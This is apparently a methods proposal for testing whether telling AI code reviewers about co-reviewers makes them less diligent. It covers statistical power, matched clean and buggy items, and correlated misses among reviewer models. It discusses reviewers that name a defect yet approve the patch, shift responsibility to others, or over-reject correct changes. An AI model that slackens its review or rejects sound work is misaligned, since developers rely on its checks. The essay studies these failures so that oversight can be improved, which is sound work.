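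The experiment should start every review in a fresh session and ask for a verdict only once, because asking again could itself change the verdict, as it may have done in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*. Repetition can also make reviews worse. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text and had models look for them. A second pass in the same session had an F1 score of 21.7, compared with 28.6 for a review in a new session. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that are correct.

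The experiment must keep the verdict conditions separate from the number conditions, which Shehata and Li's experiment did not do. Using two verdict conditions, one favourable and one unfavourable, would also show whether a model follows its co-reviewers or just becomes more cautious whenever they are mentioned.

The answer format also needs to stay the same across prompts. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tested models on hardware designs, found that asking for the reasoning before the verdict improved reviews more than any other change tested. If only the prompts that mention co-reviewers encouraged an explanation, the explanation could cause a difference that looks like an effect of mentioning co-reviewers.

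The experiment should score a reviewer's written findings separately from its verdict. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort accepted 28 faulty patches, and 16 of those reviews named the defect. If mentioning co-reviewers increases the share of reviews that name a defect and still approve, the reviewer is leaving it to others to reject the patch. If fewer reviews name the defect, the reviewer is noticing less. Tool use can then help explain the result. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, counted the turns in which review agents read, searched or ran code. Half of Claude Opus 5's runs ended by turn 35 and half of GPT-5.6 Sol's by turn 17, and Opus ran code in 9.7% of its turns. Models' habits differ so much that it is useful only to compare each model with itself.

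### A template from author labels

A small experiment from September 2026 could supply much of the method. It tested whether models treat code differently depending on which AI model supposedly wrote it. GPT-5.6 Sol generated 100 short Python functions, each in a clean version and a version identical except for one seeded bug. The clean version had to pass all its tests, and the buggy one had to fail at least one. The results come from 63 pairs, of which the experimenter checked 10 by hand and an AI agent screened the other 53.

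Three open-weight models had to choose MERGE or TEST for each version, and the versions differed only in the line naming the submitter. A test took 3 minutes and merging a bug lost 2 hours, so a test was worthwhile whenever the chance of a bug exceeded 3/120, or 2.5%. To avoid the randomness of sampling an answer, the experimenter recorded the probability each model gave to each word.

Replacing the submitter's name with a sentence about co-reviewers would turn this into a test of the main question. The stated costs would also make the fourth view precise. If the prompt adds that each co-reviewer independently catches 60% of bugs, a reviewer following the cost rule should order a test only when the probability of a bug is above 6% with one co-reviewer and 16% with two, and never with five. A reviewer that cuts back on testing much earlier, or by the same amount whatever the stated reliability,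 is not following the rule.

The original results give reason to be careful about wording. The experimenter translated the instructions into Polish and Chinese but left the code, the submitter line and the two answer words unchanged. The table shows the probability that Qwen3.6-27B answers MERGE.

| | English | Polish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean code, no label | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Buggy code, no label | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
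| Change when an invented name is added | +0.077 | −0.021 | −0.031 |
| Change when "Claude Opus 4.6" is added | +0.189 | +0.031 | +0.080 |

In English, a meaningless name made Qwen more willing to merge, but in the other two languages it made Qwen slightly less willing, so an experiment only in English would have led to the wrong conclusion about the others. The effect also varied by model. In English, gpt-oss-120B ordered more tests whichever family of models the label named, and the label "an external assistant" lowered the probability of merging the most, by 0.20. If a sentence about two reviewers had a similar effect, the model might only be reacting to the mention of any outsider.

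Language also changed Qwen's readiness to merge far more than its ability to tell clean code from buggy code. If we treat TEST as a flag and the probabilities as rates, d′ (sensitivity) is about 0.35 in English and 0.44 in Chinese, while c (bias) moves from −1.17 to −0.19. The published label effects average the clean and buggy versions, so they can't show whether a label changed hits, false alarms or both. The co-reviewer experiment should keep the matched pairs but report the two versions separately. It should also let the models reason before they answer, which the published experiment did not, because a drop in effort may appear only if the models were making some effort to begin with.

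### How many items

Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 80% of defects, and mentioning co-reviewers reduces this to 70%. Using the same items in both conditions makes the fall easier to detect, because differences in difficulty between items cancel out. How easy it is to detect then depends on how many verdicts change. For example, the reviewer might catch 15% of all defects only when working alone and another 5% only when co-reviewers are mentioned, which gives a net fall of 10 points.

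Let D be the share of items whose verdict changes, here 0.20, and δ the net fall, here 0.10. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, the number of defective items required is about

[1.96√D + 0.84√(D − δ²)]² / δ²

This gives 155 items. On that many, the reviewer would miss about 23 defects that it caught in the other condition and catch about 8 that it missed there. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 1% of the time. If each condition used different items, the experiment would need about 293 per condition.

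The number of items needed rises quickly if the effect is smaller or the model is less consistent. Detecting a fall of 5 points with the same share of changed verdicts takes about 625 items. If the reviewer stops catching 25% of the defects and starts catching another 15%, detecting the net fall of 10 points takes about 312. Running each prompt several times and averaging the results would reduce the noise from inconsistent verdicts, but can't replace a wider range of defects.

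*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) shows how counting repeated runs as separate cases can overstate the evidence. The study compared versions of an AI code-review system on eight cases, with three runs per case. One version found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. If all the runs are treated as independent, the difference has a p-value of 0.017. But a system that finds a defect once tends to find it again. In 21 of the 32 combinations of case and version, the three runs were all hits or all misses. When the two versions are compared case by case, the better one did better on five cases and tied on the other three, and the p-value rises to 0.0625. Kwon therefore withdrew the claim of a difference and estimated that detecting a medium-sized one would need 12 to 25 cases.

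Results from the same item resemble one another, which statisticians call clustering, so each extra result adds less information than a new item would. If the correlation between repeats is 0.8, reviewing each of 31 items five times gives 155 reviews but only about as much information as 37 independent ones. Testing several paraphrases of a prompt on the same item, or planting several bugs in one file, creates the same problem. To estimate uncertainty, the analysis should resample whole items, keeping each item's repeats, wordings and both versions together.

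Testing many conditions at once also weakens an experiment. *ROUTEAUDIT* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) tested ways of choosing between automatic checks on 1,319 maths problems. After correcting for 408 comparisons, it had only a 44% chance of detecting a true 3-point gain. An experimenter with 15 prompts could avoid this by naming a few main comparisons in advance. Even ten comparisons, with a standard correction, would raise the number of defective items needed from 155 to about 263.

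### Why sound items are needed

Experiments that test a reviewer only on planted defects can make it look much better than it is. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026), a model reviewed new analysis tools after automatic tests. It stopped 46 of the 47 planted defects that reached it, but also rejected 40 of 69 correct changes. If mentioning co-reviewers made such a reviewer less likely to object, the main effect might be fewer rejections of correct changes, which an experiment without correct changes would miss.

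The experiment also needs harder items than Zhou's, because a reviewer that catches 98% of defects can become somewhat less careful without missing many more. *RTLReviewBench* found that real bugs exposed failures that artificial bugs hid. Harder items must still be solvable, and *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) offers planted errors that its researchers had verified were detectable. Real bugs from past projects are another source. Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 reviews of open-source changes containing human-confirmed bugs, and the best agent caught 71.9% of the bugs within its top five comments. That rate leaves room for a decline, but each change would need to be paired with a repaired version.

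Detecting a fall in false alarms from 20% to 12%, as in the earlier case where only the threshold moved, takes about 194 sound items if 12% of verdicts change from flag to approval and 4% change the other way. About 200 matched pairs would therefore be enough for the simplest comparison on both sound and flawed items. Reviewing all 400 items once under each of 15 prompts, with the wording of each prompt chosen at random for every item, would take 6,000 reviews per model.

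People who don't know which prompt produced a flag should also check every flag on a "sound" item, because the item may have a real defect. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, reviewers rejected officially correct patches 27 times, and 24 of those rejections pointed to a real defect, usually one that the official fix shared. The experimenter should divide the number of false flags by the number of sound items, not by the total number of flags, because the false share of flags can rise even when there are fewer false flags. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, a structured prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false flags on machine-learning papers from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%.

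### How large a drop matters

A statistically clear fall in each reviewer's catch rate can still leave a developer better off with more reviewers. Suppose that one reviewer working alone catches 70% of defects and that any single flag is enough to stop a change. Three reviewers whose misses are independent would catch more than that if each caught more than about 33%, since 1 − 0.67³ is 0.70. With two reviewers, each would need to catch more than about 45%.

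Real reviewers tend to miss the same defects, which leaves much less room for a fall. Song found that Claude Opus 4.6 caught 56 of 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 caught 64, but 35 of those errors were caught by both. Together they caught 85, while independent reviewers with the same rates would have caught about 96. The counts imply a correlation of 0.31 between their misses, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges from seven model families on a language task. Their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. In Hu and colleagues' study, the correlations between checks ranged from 0.57 to 0.88, probably because the checks shared models and candidate answers.

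If each reviewer misses a share m of defects and the correlation between misses is φ, two reviewers both miss a defect with probability

m² + φm(1 − m)

For three, the answer also depends on how the misses bunch together. A common model, the beta-binomial, gives every defect its own difficulty, and the chance that all three miss it is then

m[m(1 − φ) + φ][m(1 − φ) + 2φ] / (1 + φ)

The table applies these formulas to the measured correlations. The last two columns show the hit rate at which a group does no better than one reviewer that catches 70%.

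| Correlation between misses | Three reviewers catch, at 70% each | Three reviewers catch, at 60% each | Break-even rate for three | Break-even rate for two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 94% | 33% | 45% |
| 0.31 | 90% | 84% | 44% | 53% |
| 0.39 | 88% | 81% | 47% | 55% |
| 0.57 | 83% | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| 0.88 | 74% | 64% | 66% | 67% |

If each reviewer's detection rate falls by 10 points, the benefit of using three reviewers instead of one shrinks by about 30% when the correlation is 0.31 and by nearly 40% when it is 0.39. Three reviewers still do much better than one in both cases, but at a correlation of 0.88 they catch fewer defects than one reviewer alone. The experiment therefore matters most to developers who run several copies of one model, since copies are the most likely to miss the same defects.

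The correlations come from different tasks, and those from Kohli and from Hu and colleagues include mistakes in both directions, not only missed defects, so the table shows how the margin shrinks but not the exact margin for a particular set of code reviewers. It also leaves out false alarms. Three independent reviewers that each wrongly flag 20% of sound changes would together block 49% of those changes, so a developer might welcome a somewhat higher threshold.

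Mentioning co-reviewers could also change the correlation between reviewers' misses. If every reviewer responds by skipping the hardest files, their misses will overlap more than they did when each worked alone, and the group will miss more defects than one would predict from the individual hit rates. To measure this, an experimenter can have three different models review every item, first with no mention of the others and then with a sentence about them, and count the defects that all three miss in each case.
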